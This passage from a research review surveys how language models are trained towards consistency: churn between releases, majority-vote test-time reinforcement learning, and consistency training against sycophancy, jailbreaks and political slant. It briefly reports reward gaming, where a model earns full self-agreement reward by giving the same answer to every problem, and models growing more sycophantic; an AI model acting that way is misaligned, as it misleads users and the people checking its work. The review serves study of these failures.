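If that is right, the method could fail on questions where each version always gives the same answer but the versions disagree with each other. Suppose 70 percent of versions always write the daughter's message and 30 percent always refuse. Both partners would start out writing it in 49 percent of pairs, and the partners would differ in 42 percent. If partners that differ are equally likely to settle on either answer, 70 percent of pairs still end up writing the message. Partners now always agree with each other, but models from two separate pairs contradict each other 42 percent of the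 time, as often as models trained without a penalty. If three models trained together and settled on their majority answer, that figure would fall to 34 percent.

Some of the extra agreement on images was also shared mistakes. When an ordinary ImageNet model misclassified an image, a model from another run gave the same wrong label 55 percent of the time. That figure rose to 62 percent for models distilled from an ensemble and 68 percent for codistilled models. On correctly classified images, codistillation did not reduce churn more than ensemble distillation on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, so its advantage on those datasets came from repeating the same errors more often. When a question has no agreed answer, nobody can tell whether models are agreeing on a right answer or a shared mistake.

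### Matching the previous release

Users compare a new model with the one they had before, and not with versions that nobody released. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, looked for the most accurate new classifier whose average divergence from the old one stays below a fixed limit. They proved that, for common measures of loss and divergence, the best solution is a mixture,

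h(x) = λ·p(x) + (1 − λ)·g(x),

where g(x) is the old model's set of probabilities for input x, p(x) is the true set, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the limit.

Distillation from the old model leads to the same mixture. The developer mixes each training label with the old model's prediction, in the proportions λ and 1 − λ, and trains the new model on the result. The developer can therefore limit churn by adjusting λ instead of solving a constrained optimisation problem.

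To test this, Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 examples and trained replacements on those plus 1,000 new ones, repeating each experiment 100 times. They compared only settings that were at least as accurate as retraining from scratch. On CIFAR-10, retraining from scratch changed 52 percent of the old model's answers, codistillation 45 percent, and distillation from the old model 29 percent. These rates are high partly because the training sets were tiny. Codistillation did worse than distillation because its penalty compares the two new models with each other and not with the old one.

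*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) applied distillation from the old model to language models. It counted the questions that the old model got right and the new one got wrong. After fine-tuning on HellaSwag, a test that asks for the most likely continuation of a short scene, Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 were almost equally accurate, at 72.7 and 72.9 percent. Yet Llama 2 missed about one in seven of the questions that Llama 1 had answered correctly.

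MUSCLE fine-tunes a small set of weights added to the new base model. If the model in training predicts the next token correctly, the loss pulls its probabilities towards those of the ordinary new model, and otherwise towards the old model's. The table shows the percentage change in the number of lost answers compared with an ordinary update. A summary counts as lost if it scored lower than the old model's.

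| Update | Scene continuation | Physical common sense | School mathematics | Dialogue summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | −41 | −34 | −11 | −16 |
| Vicuna 1.3 to Vicuna 1.5 | −39 | −29 | −9 | −22 |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | +8 | −2 | −29 | −27 |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | −5 | −1 | −2 | −18 |

The often-quoted 40 percent reduction in lost answers is the best case, and one update lost more answers with MUSCLE than without it. On the multiple-choice tests, MUSCLE helped most when the old and new models were about equally accurate. In the Llama update, it also raised HellaSwag accuracy from 72.9 to 79.5 percent, which cut total errors by 24 percent, so part of the drop in lost answers came from the model being more accurate overall.

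### Answers lost between releases in 2026

Developers still release models that fail many questions their predecessors answered correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared the old and new versions in five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the new models failed 25 to 29 percent of the questions the old models had answered correctly. The share was 10 to 25 percent on HumanEval, a small programming test, and 5 to 55 percent on the MATH set of competition problems.

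Average scores can hide these losses. Llama 3.1's accuracy on MMLU-Pro differed from Llama 3's by less than one point, but the newer model lost 29 percent of the older one's correct answers. The 55 percent loss on MATH came from an update of Mistral's model that raised overall accuracy by 1.8 points. Some of the lost multiple-choice answers were probably lucky guesses, since the losses were concentrated on questions where the old model had been less confident.

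Whether a passage answers a search query is closer to a judgement call. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive releases of language models grade passages from 0 to 3 with unchanged instructions, and compared their grades with those of human assessors. With a simple prompt, agreement with the assessors fell by 28.0 percent from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini and by 2.3 percent from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash.

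The 28.0 percent must be a share of all passages, although the paper describes it as a share of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades. GPT-4o Mini was correct on 56 to 60 percent of passages, depending on the dataset, so losing 28 percent of its correct grades would lower accuracy by at most 17 points, and accuracy fell by at least 20. GPT-5 Mini therefore misgraded nearly half of the passages that its predecessor had graded correctly. By the same reasoning, Gemini 3.8 Flash misgraded about one in twenty of the passages that its own predecessor had graded correctly.

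To find out why grades changed, Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the old and new reasoning within the Gemini Flash family. With the simple prompt, it attributed 31 percent of the losses to giving one aspect of a passage too much weight, and 14 percent to reading the criteria too strictly. These classifications are a model's judgements, although the researchers checked 50 by hand. Versions that disagree about the father's driving could differ in similar ways, such as in how much weight they give to honesty or how strictly they read a rule against deception.

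Successive releases differ partly because developers change them on purpose, so they are not versions in the sense used here. These counts do not separate intended changes from accidents of training, and they cover only questions with a reference answer.

### Why fidelity preserves accidents

A model trained to match its predecessor copies the results of deliberate choices and of chance alike. Suppose the released model writes the daughter's message with probability 0.05 because of its seed, while 55 percent of the raters in the new training data would write it. If the developer sets λ to 0.5, the new model's target is

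0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.30,

so its most likely answer is still to refuse. If every later release copies the one before it in the same way, the probability rises to 0.43, then 0.49, then 0.52. It takes four updates before the model's most likely answer matches that of most raters. With λ at 0.2, it takes eleven. If the developer distils on such requests without any labels for them, the old answer is the whole target and the accident never fades.

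Copying only the old model's correct answers reduces churn less than copying all of them, and it requires knowing which answers are correct. An earlier method by Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues used the old model's predictions only where they matched the correct label. In a CIFAR-10 test by Jiang and colleagues, churn was 46 percent with that method and 29 percent when the new model learned from all the old predictions. Echterhoff and colleagues see value in keeping the old model's mistakes when the new model cannot correct them, because users may have learned to work around those mistakes. They also warn that their method could pass on the old model's biases, a risk they did not test.

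Fidelity and consensus can therefore give equally stable but different answers. If 70 percent of versions would write the message and the first release is a random draw, perfect copying leaves a 30 percent chance that every later release refuses. Having the first release follow the majority of eleven versions lowers that chance to about 8 percent. A developer could pay for an ensemble once, at the first release, and carry its consensus forward through distillation. The slow fading calculated above would then also delay justified changes, such as a new answer after doctors find a better way to test whether older people can drive safely.

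## What happens when language models are trained towards their own majority answer?

A developer with only one model can still take a majority vote by asking it the same question many times. The answers vary between samples, and the most frequent one can serve as the label for further training. Researchers have tested this mostly on mathematics problems, where they can check afterwards whether the majority answer was right.

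### The majority-vote reward

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the method test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the same questions it will be tested on, without seeing the answers. For each question, the model writes 64 solutions. A program extracts the final answer from each one and uses the most frequent answer as the label. It then keeps 32 of the solutions for training and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.

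The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for that question. It makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The updated model then answers again, the program takes a new vote, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer in 40 percent of its solutions to a problem, the right answer in 30 percent, and various other wrong answers in the rest. The 40 percent answer will usually win the vote and become the label. Suppose also that each update multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by 1.5 and leaves the proportions among the other answers unchanged, although real updates vary in size. The table shows the percentage of solutions that give each answer if that wrong answer keeps winning.

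| Updates | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 84 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 97 | 1 | 1 |

The gap between the two answers grows from 10 percentage points to 96, although the model has received no new information about the problem.

Chance matters most at the start. With 64 solutions, the right answer would win the first vote about one time in six. If the wrong answer wins and rises to 50 percent, the right answer has about a 1 percent chance of winning the next vote. Two runs that differ only in their seed can therefore settle on different answers, one right and one wrong, and each model will end up giving its answer almost every time.

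### Gains on mathematics

The method often works well. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, it raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model specialised in mathematics from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. The model's average score on three mathematics tests and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 31.1 to 54.9 percent, although its GPQA score fell slightly. The average for an 8-billion-weight Llama model rose less, from 26.8 to 35.0 percent.

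Trained models also became more accurate than their own majority vote had been before training. On AMC, another set of competition problems, a small Qwen model's solutions were on average over 20 points more accurate than its earlier majority vote of 16 solutions. This is possible because practice on one problem can improve answers to others, and better answers produce better labels in the next round. Accuracy also rose on test sets the model had not trained on. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the method did almost as well as training on the true answers.

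The gain on AIME is surprising, because the first majority labels were right for only 37 percent of the problems. Zuo and colleagues attribute it to what they call lucky hits, where a wrong label still produces the correct reward. If the true answer is 15 and the label is 12, a solution that answers 9 gets a reward of 0, just as it would with the true label. This happened often because the model's wrong answers were scattered. The most frequent answer made up only 16.6 percent of the total, and 92 percent of the rewards were correct. The 92 percent figure makes the method look better than it is, because the model started out right about 13 percent of the time. A rule that gave every solution 0 would have been correct for about 87 percent of them and taught the model nothing.

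The method depends heavily on what the model can already do. When Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise found significant gains only where the model already suited the task. Some of the improvement on easy problems may come from learning to finish before the program cut solutions off at 3,072 tokens. The average solution to the easiest problems shrank from about 2,300 tokens to about 620.

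### When the majority is wrong

Taking more samples does not correct a false majority, a case in which the most frequent answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for questions with two possible answers. Let ρ be the probability that a single sample is right, and m the number of samples. The probability that the vote differs from the model's own most likely answer is at most

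exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²),

which shrinks quickly as m grows. If ρ is below one half, however, the model's most likely answer is the wrong one, and a larger vote finds it more reliably. A model that is right 40 percent of the time wins a vote of 11 samples about 25 percent of the time and a vote of 101 samples about 2 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues add that developers generally cannot identify such cases without outside information, because a decisive wrong majority looks the same as a decisive right one.

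They ran the method with five models on six tests and reported accuracy at the end of training, since a developer without correct answers would not know when to stop. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 combinations and fell in four, and training collapsed in the other three. In one collapse, on the AIME problems from 2025, agreement among a small Qwen model's samples approached 100 percent while its accuracy fell from below 1 percent to zero. The same model's accuracy fell much further on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, from 39.5 to 10.9 percent.

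In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw accuracy rise early in training and then drop sharply as the variety of answers shrank. Eventually the model gave the same final answer to every problem in a batch, and then across batches. The reward doesn't prevent this, because a model that answers "1" to every problem always agrees with itself and so earns the full reward.

A model can also lose correct answers while its average score improves. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems across three models and four test sets. They counted a problem as lost if at least half of the model's early samples were right and that share later fell by more than 20 percentage points. They counted it as learned if the share rose from under 15 percent to at least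 50 percent. The table gives percentages of the problems in each test set.

| Model and test | Lost | Learned | Right throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH-500 | 53.8 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AMC | 12.0 | 1.2 | 24.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH-500 | 13.8 | 0.6 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AMC | 1.2 | 0.0 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
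| Qwen3 4B, MATH-500 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 74.4 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row but one. Some of the rows are weak evidence, since 3.3 percent of an AIME test is a single problem. Qwen3 4B was mostly unharmed because it already got about three quarters of the MATH-500 problems right, so training towards its majority answers mostly reinforced correct ones. At the other extreme, a model that can solve almost nothing has few correct answers to lose. The Llama model was between these extremes and suffered the most damage, because it could solve many of the problems but also produced plausible wrong answers that became the majority.

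The definitions make the contrast look starker than it is. A problem on which the model improves from 30 to 95 percent counts as neither lost nor learned, although one would expect rewarding a correct majority to produce this kind of gain. The Llama figures for MATH-500 are also hard to reconcile with the model's average score, which rose from 43.9 to 52.1 percent. Accuracy on lost problems fell by 63 points on average, so even with the changes in the other categories, the final average could be at most about 45 percent. The two measurements probably come from different samples or different points in training. The loss of correct answers therefore seems real, but its size is uncertain.

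Lin and colleagues also found that, on MATH-500 problems the Llama model ended up losing or never solved, the right answer won about 58 percent of the early votes and almost none in the last third of training. Some of that decline is expected because the researchers selected these problems by how they ended. The majority answer also changed often from one step to the next before it settled. This flip rate is more useful to a developer, who can measure it without knowing any correct answers, and it dropped before accuracy did.

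### Letting the copies argue first

If the first vote matters so much, improving the answers before counting them may help. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues do this in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) with a method called MACA, which they first released in 2025. Three copies of a model each answer a problem. Each copy then reads the others' reasoning and answers again, and the majority answer in this second round becomes the consensus.

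The best variants of MACA train on pairs of complete solutions, one that reached the consensus answer and one that did not, and make the first more likely relative to the second. The model therefore learns from the whole line of reasoning and from the other copies' arguments, whereas the majority-vote reward gives it only a 1 or a 0.

Samanta and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 8 billion weights. After training, the accuracy of the largest, a Llama model, rose from 22.9 to 46.0 percent on the MATH problems when working alone, and from 32.8 to 59.7 percent when three copies debated. Training on the consensus did about as well as training on the true answers. The researchers limited each response to 256 tokens, and part of the gain came from producing a readable answer within that limit. For the smallest model, the share of responses with no readable answer on the school mathematics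 test GSM8K fell from 13.8 to 0.6 percent. The improvements persisted in tests without the length limit.

The next table compares three ways of training on a majority. It shows the change in accuracy on GSM8K, in percentage points, when one copy of the model works alone.

| Training signal | Qwen 2B | Llama 3B | Phi 4B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote, reward of 1 or 0 | +24.5 | −22.3 | +4.8 | −13.5 |
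| Plain vote, pairs of solutions | +15.9 | +1.6 | +5.9 | +12.9 |
| Vote after debate, pairs of solutions | +23.8 | +3.7 | +7.3 | +18.2 |

The plain majority-vote reward seriously harmed both Llama models. Most of the recovery came from switching to pairs of solutions. Debate added a further 1 to 8 points on this test and 7 to 14 on the harder MATH problems.

Debate partly answers Kelly's objection that a vote ignores reasons, because a copy with a good argument for a minority answer can persuade the others before the vote. If it fails to persuade them, training makes its reasoning less likely, however good the argument was. Samanta and colleagues warn that the method could amplify a model's existing biases, and that it needs a model competent enough to reach a meaningful consensus.

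### Repairs

The simplest precaution is to avoid training the model towards a weak majority answer. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts the most frequent answer as correct only when agreement is strong, and adds negative labels that steer the model away from some of the other answers. In the worked example, a threshold of 50 percent would have blocked the first update, but it would not have helped if 80 percent of the model's initial samples had given the wrong answer.

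Wang and colleagues make a softer version of the same adjustment. They limit the size of an update when the majority is weak, and they store solutions to problems on which all samples once agreed, so that later votes do not overwrite them. Their method matched or beat the best of three alternatives in 24 of the 30 combinations. On the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions, the small Qwen model that had dropped to 10.9 percent with the plain reward reached 45.3 percent. Like a threshold, this method protects against unstable majorities but not against wrong answers that the model gives consistently.

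An outside check can catch a confident error. Lin and colleagues point to a 2026 method by Liao and others that verifies answers with external tools. A short program can show that a number doesn't solve an equation even if all 64 samples agree on it. This kind of check doesn't help with questions like whether the daughter should send her message, which no program can test.

Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, look for a check inside the model by holding a second vote. After the first set of samples, they make a temporary copy of the model and train it for one step to avoid the words it was most confident about. The copy then answers the same question. If p₀ and p₁ are an answer's shares of the first and second votes, the label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean,

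2p₀p₁/(p₀ + p₁).

Suppose the wrong answer from the worked example falls from 40 percent in the first vote to 10 percent in the second, while the right one falls only from 30 to 25. Their scores are then 0.16 and 0.27, so the right answer becomes the label. If the wrong answer had kept 30 percent, it would have won with 0.34. The method therefore relies on right answers keeping more of their votes under the disturbance than wrong ones do. That may not happen when an error runs through everything the model has learned.

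Ye and colleagues train the model only on the reasoning before its final answer, so it can't raise its reward simply by making a popular answer more likely. They also replace the reward of 1 or 0 with the share of samples that gave the same answer. In the worked example, the wrong answer would earn 0.4, and the right one, though less common, would still earn 0.3.

Wu, Tan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct answers to hard problems are often in the minority. Two other repairs treat minority answers in opposite ways. One, by Lin and colleagues, applies while the majority on a problem keeps changing. It reduces the majority's reward and gives a small reward to any other answer that reaches a quarter of the samples. Once a contested vote settles, the method skips most updates on that problem. For the Llama model on MATH-500, these changes cut lost problems from 53.8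 to 24.0 percent and raised average accuracy from 52.1 to 57.3 percent. The small reward goes to wrong minority answers as well as right ones, and setting it too high made results worse.

*Learning from Consensus and Disagreement* (Guo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoDA, a method that penalises minority answers instead. CoDA groups ten solutions by their final answer and shows one from the largest group to a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training writes its own solution without seeing that one, and learns to match the frozen copy's probabilities for each next token. A second loss term lowers the probability of a minority solution, and does so more strongly if the solution has become more likely than it was under the original model.

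Without that second term, accuracy on the 2025 problems of HMMT, a student mathematics tournament, improved early and then declined more than with any other variant. Accuracy was most stable when the researchers used the true answers to remove problems with false majorities, so false majorities probably caused much of the decline. The full method came between the two. The penalty raised the smaller model's average over five tests to 36.1 percent, from either 34.4 or 35.3 (two figures were published for consensus alone). The penalty may stabilize training by keeping scattered errors from spreading, but it also suppresses correct minority answers.

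The table shows average accuracy, in percent, before training and after training with the plain majority reward, with each repair, and with reinforcement learning on the true answers. The studies use different tests, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Repair and model | Before | Majority reward | Repaired | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second vote (Du and colleagues), Llama 3.2 3B | 27.3 | 27.8 | 31.4 | 31.5 |
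| Second vote, Qwen3 8B | 44.9 | 50.2 | 50.9 | 53.5 |
| Answer left out of update (Ye and colleagues), Llama 3.2 3B | 28.0 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Answer left out of update, Qwen2.5 7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |
| Minority rewarded (Lin and colleagues), Llama 3.2 3B | 17.3 | 24.1 | 29.2 | not reported |
| Minority rewarded, Qwen2.5 7B | 36.3 | 42.3 | 45.5 | not reported |
| Minority penalised (Guo and colleagues), Qwen3 1.7B | 29.7 | 31.4 | 36.1 | 32.7 |
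| Minority penalised, Qwen3 4B | 52.0 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 54.4 |

Every repair improved on the plain reward, by 0.3 to 5.1 points. Ye and colleagues' comparison probably understates the difference, because when a rival method collapsed late in training, they reported its best earlier result. They could find that result only because they had a validation set with correct answers.

### From samples to versions, and from sums to values

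All these votes count samples from one model or its copies, while a consensus target counts answers from different versions. Suppose that 70 percent of versions write the daughter's message in 60 percent of their replies, and the other 30 percent refuse in 60 percent of theirs. Single replies from two randomly drawn versions would disagree about half the time. Training each version on its own majority, until it always gives its more likely answer, lowers the disagreement rate only to 42 percent. Greedy decoding would achieve the same rate without any training.

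A developer could instead pool the samples from all the versions and reward each version for matching the pooled majority, so that every version is trained towards the same label. None of these experiments tested pooling, so it is unknown whether it would also slow the growth of false majorities.

The other gap is that researchers can check the answers to mathematics problems. If agreement rises while accuracy falls, they can see it and stop training or choose an earlier version of the model. With the daughter's request, a developer would see only the rising agreement. If the model writes the message in 55 percent of its replies, five updates of the size used in the worked example would raise that to 90 percent, whether or not there was a good reason to write it.

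Lucky hits would not help much either. On a mathematics problem, most wrong answers differ from a wrong label, so they still receive the correct reward of 0. But if the only choices are to write the message or refuse, and one of them is right, a wrong label makes every reward wrong, because wrong replies earn 1 and right replies earn 0. So even if moral questions have correct answers, those with only two possible answers would lack the protection that scattered errors give in mathematics.

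## What has training for consistency done to moral and political answers?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a large language model to match reruns of itself on value-laden inputs. The closest experiments train a model to agree with other companies' models, or to agree with itself when the prompt changes.

### A weighted consensus of moral ratings

The closest attempt is by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*. They combined several models' moral ratings into a consensus and then adjusted the model whose ratings were furthest from it. They used 42,501 conflicts from the Reddit forum described earlier, which GPT-4o mini condensed into neutral summaries. Each model rated how acceptable the behaviour was, from 0 to 1, by five standards: justice, virtue, common sense,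 deontology (which judges acts by duties and rules) and utilitarianism (which judges them by their consequences).

A plain average would give every model the same weight. Yuan and colleagues instead assume that the behaviour is either acceptable or unacceptable by a given standard, and that each model has a typical rating for each kind of case, with some spread around it. When a model gives a rating a, the odds that the behaviour is acceptable change by a factor of

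(likelihood of a if it is acceptable) / (likelihood of a if it is unacceptable).

Multiplying these factors across the models gives the consensus for one case. The program starts with a guess at each model's typical ratings, calculates the consensus for all cases, and uses it to re-estimate the typical ratings. It repeats the last two steps until the numbers stabilize.

In a group of four models, GPT-4o mini typically rated acceptable behaviour 0.66 and unacceptable behaviour 0.42. Llama 2 13B's typical ratings were closer together, at 0.53 and 0.40. A rating of 0.66 from GPT-4o mini therefore multiplies the odds that a behaviour is acceptable by about 4.7, while a rating of 0.53 from Llama multiplies them by only 1.3. Yuan and colleagues call this difference reliability, but they judge it by whether a model's ratings separate the cases as the group's do, without using any outside answers.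 If three of the four models shared a prejudice, the fourth model's ratings would count for less because they didn't reflect it.

To adjust a model, the researchers made copies of the tokens that spell the name of a moral theory, such as "deontology". They trained only a small output layer and the numbers that represent those copies. The loss grows as the model's rating moves away from the consensus and as each copied token moves away from the original. The rest of the model stays fixed, so a request that doesn't contain the new tokens, like the daughter's, would get the same reply as before.

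The table shows how well the adjusted model's verdicts matched the consensus, measured by F1 score. The score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the model misses an "acceptable" verdict in the consensus or adds one that isn't there.

| Models in the consensus | Model adjusted | Deontology, before and after | Utilitarianism, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 13B | 37.7, 59.0 | 41.6, 49.8 |
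| The same four and Moonshot | Llama 2 13B | 38.8, 44.9 | 40.8, 46.7 |
| Four Llama models | Llama 2 7B | 39.8, 37.9 | 43.1, 39.1 |

The last row is the most relevant to alternative versions of a model, because all four models come from one developer. Their ratings clustered around 0.5, most of the models agreed poorly with their own consensus, and the adjustment made agreement slightly worse. Yuan and colleagues count this in the method's favour, because the method does not invent a consensus where there is none. But the formula still produces a number for every case, so a developer would have to check the agreement scores to learn that the number meant little.

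Yuan and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence for the consensus. First, they take a model's successful adjustment to the consensus as a sign that it contains coherent moral knowledge, but a model could also learn to match a prejudice if the others applied it regularly enough. Second, they added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random. Plain averages shifted with the fake model's answers, while the weighted consensus hardly changed. This shows that the weighted consensus resists noise, but not that it resists errors the models share. The researchers acknowledge this, saying that they seek "coherence over correctness" because such dilemmas rarely have an objectively correct answer.

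Models' verdicts on this kind of post can also be checked against human verdicts. In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) asked seven models to assign blame in more than 10,000 posts from the Reddit forum. The models agreed little with each other, but their combined verdicts came close to the users' consensus. Pooling can therefore bring models' verdicts closer to human opinion, or at least to opinion on that forum.

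A vote among models does not always produce an answer. In one Reddit post, the writer had refused to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for a sister with social anxiety. Of seven models, two blamed the writer, two blamed the sister, two blamed nobody and one blamed both, so a vote would have ended in a three-way tie. The most popular comment on the post blamed the writer.

### Answering as if a remark were not there

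A single model can also contradict itself. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) found contradictions in up to 78 percent of answer pairs, depending on the scenario and the moral theory. One remedy is to train the model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains an irrelevant remark.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, start with a plain prompt x and an altered prompt x′, which adds a cue such as "I like answer A". The model answers x, and its answer y becomes the target for x′. Training then minimises

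−log q(y given x′),

where q is the probability that the model in training gives to y. Nobody has to write a model answer. A second method leaves the output alone and instead brings the network's internal activations on x′ closer to its activations on x.

The researchers tested both methods on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. The table shows how often, in percent, each model avoided sycophancy when the user suggested a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question.

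| Model | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

Accuracy on the unaltered questions changed by less than 3 points in every case. These are questions of fact, so applying the result to moral advice is an inference.

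Refusals are closer to a question of values. Irpan and colleagues also trained models to refuse a dangerous request in disguise (a jailbreak) if they refused the undisguised one. Training on answers cut the share of jailbreaks that worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8 to 2.9 percent on one test. It also reduced the share of harmless requests resembling jailbreaks that the model answered, from 98 to 73 percent.

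The method assumes that the answer to the plain prompt is good. Irpan and colleagues kept only the dangerous requests that the model already refused when asked plainly, because otherwise the training could have made the model consistently unsafe. Africa and Mani (2026) describe a similar failure, in which models that were already sycophantic became more so.

The versions differ in their plain answers. Suppose the daughter adds that she thinks the lie is justified, and this remark sways all ten versions into writing her message. If consistency training worked perfectly, each version would return to the answer it gives without the remark, so seven would write the message and three would refuse. The training would then have created disagreement on a prompt where all ten versions had agreed.

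Consistency training also fails to teach a model which hints to follow. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four variants of it on two models, with 2 and 8 billion weights. They took questions that a model got wrong without help and added a hint naming either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint more than half the time. Training reduced the effect of both kinds by about the same amount. Depending on the method, the drop for right hints ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong hints.

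This follows from the objective, which a model can satisfy perfectly by ignoring every hint. Gupta and colleagues tried to fix the problem for one method by using the correct labels. They kept correct targets and replaced wrong ones with the correct answer when the hint had named it. The trained models still didn't distinguish right hints from wrong ones, and resisted wrong hints less than before.

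The training's effect also depended on where the hint appeared. In training, every hint came before the question. When the researchers moved the hints to the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the errors that wrong hints caused.

Judging a moral question includes deciding which remarks are irrelevant. The daughter's "I really hope you agree with me" gives no reason for the lie, but "he hit a parked car last week" does. Gupta and colleagues used only hints without supporting evidence, so their experiment doesn't show that a model would start to ignore relevant facts like the parked car. But a developer who trains a model to disregard what users say about their own situation should test for that.

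### Even-handed answers on politics

Political topics allow another kind of consistency check, because many come in opposing pairs. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety asked GPT-5.5 for the same kind of criticism of Christianity and Islam. It wrote a ten-point critique of Christianity but declined a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered narrower criticisms instead. Neither reply alone shows bias. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 such pairs, including socialism and capitalism, and a training method with two rewards.

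The first reward is for balance. For each training topic, a language model writes one left-leaning reply and one right-leaning reply. A judge, also a language model, places the trained model's reply on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and the reward is highest at 3. The second reward is for helpfulness, and is lowest for refusals and heavy hedging and highest for direct, thoughtful answers.

A model trained only for balance can get its reward by hedging, because a reply that commits to nothing leans neither way, while one trained only for helpfulness can argue for whatever the prompt asks, using slanted rhetoric for each side. Phan and colleagues therefore mix balance and helpfulness prompts in one training run. On the balance prompts, they also multiply the balance reward by a separate helpfulness score, so an evenly worded reply that avoids the question gets little reward.

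After training on about 500 prompts of each kind, a Qwen model with 14 billion weights improved from 20.9 to 61.5 percent on balance and from 51.6 to 95.1 percent on helpfulness. The best of the other models tested, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4 and 87.6 percent. This comparison somewhat favours the trained model, because the judges in training and testing, though different language models, used the same list of manipulative techniques. A separate test by Anthropic, with quite different prompts, is better evidence. On that test, the Qwen model improved from 82 to 98 percent, and the best of the other models scored 91 percent.

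Instructions alone did less than consistency training. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, the replies became more balanced but also less helpful, at about the same rate.

This kind of training would probably bring versions closer together, although Phan and colleagues did not compare reruns. The two reference replies stay the same across seeds, so every version moves towards the same midpoint. That midpoint can differ from the versions' consensus. If ten versions average 2 on the judge's scale, their consensus leans left, but the balance reward pulls them all to 3.

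Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint between two camps may not be what most people think, and they suggest a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly chosen people who deliberate, as another source of targets. They also warn that training will teach the model to reproduce any slant in the reference replies as if it were balance. The daughter's request doesn't divide into left and right, so a developer would first have to decide which two replies count as the extremes.

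### More decisive, but no more accurate

Consistent answers are easy to mistake for good judgement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model to argue better about moral dilemmas, expecting its judgements to improve too. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic works, including *Les Misérables*, and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both duties in each. The model wrote eight arguments for each dilemma under each of five ethical theories. It then compared the arguments in pairs, judging each pair in both orders, and training rewarded the winning arguments.

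The table shows results, in percent, on dilemmas and fables from outside the training set. The last column shows the untrained model's results with four chosen examples in its prompt.

| Measure | Before | After training | Four examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that change when the options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| Advice that avoids a direct answer | 25.5 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
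| Conflicts in which the model sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3 | 44.0 | 26.8 |
| Posts whose framing the model accepts without question | 5.2 | 7.5 | 29.0 |
| Fables matched to the right moral | 56.5 | 53.4 | not tested |

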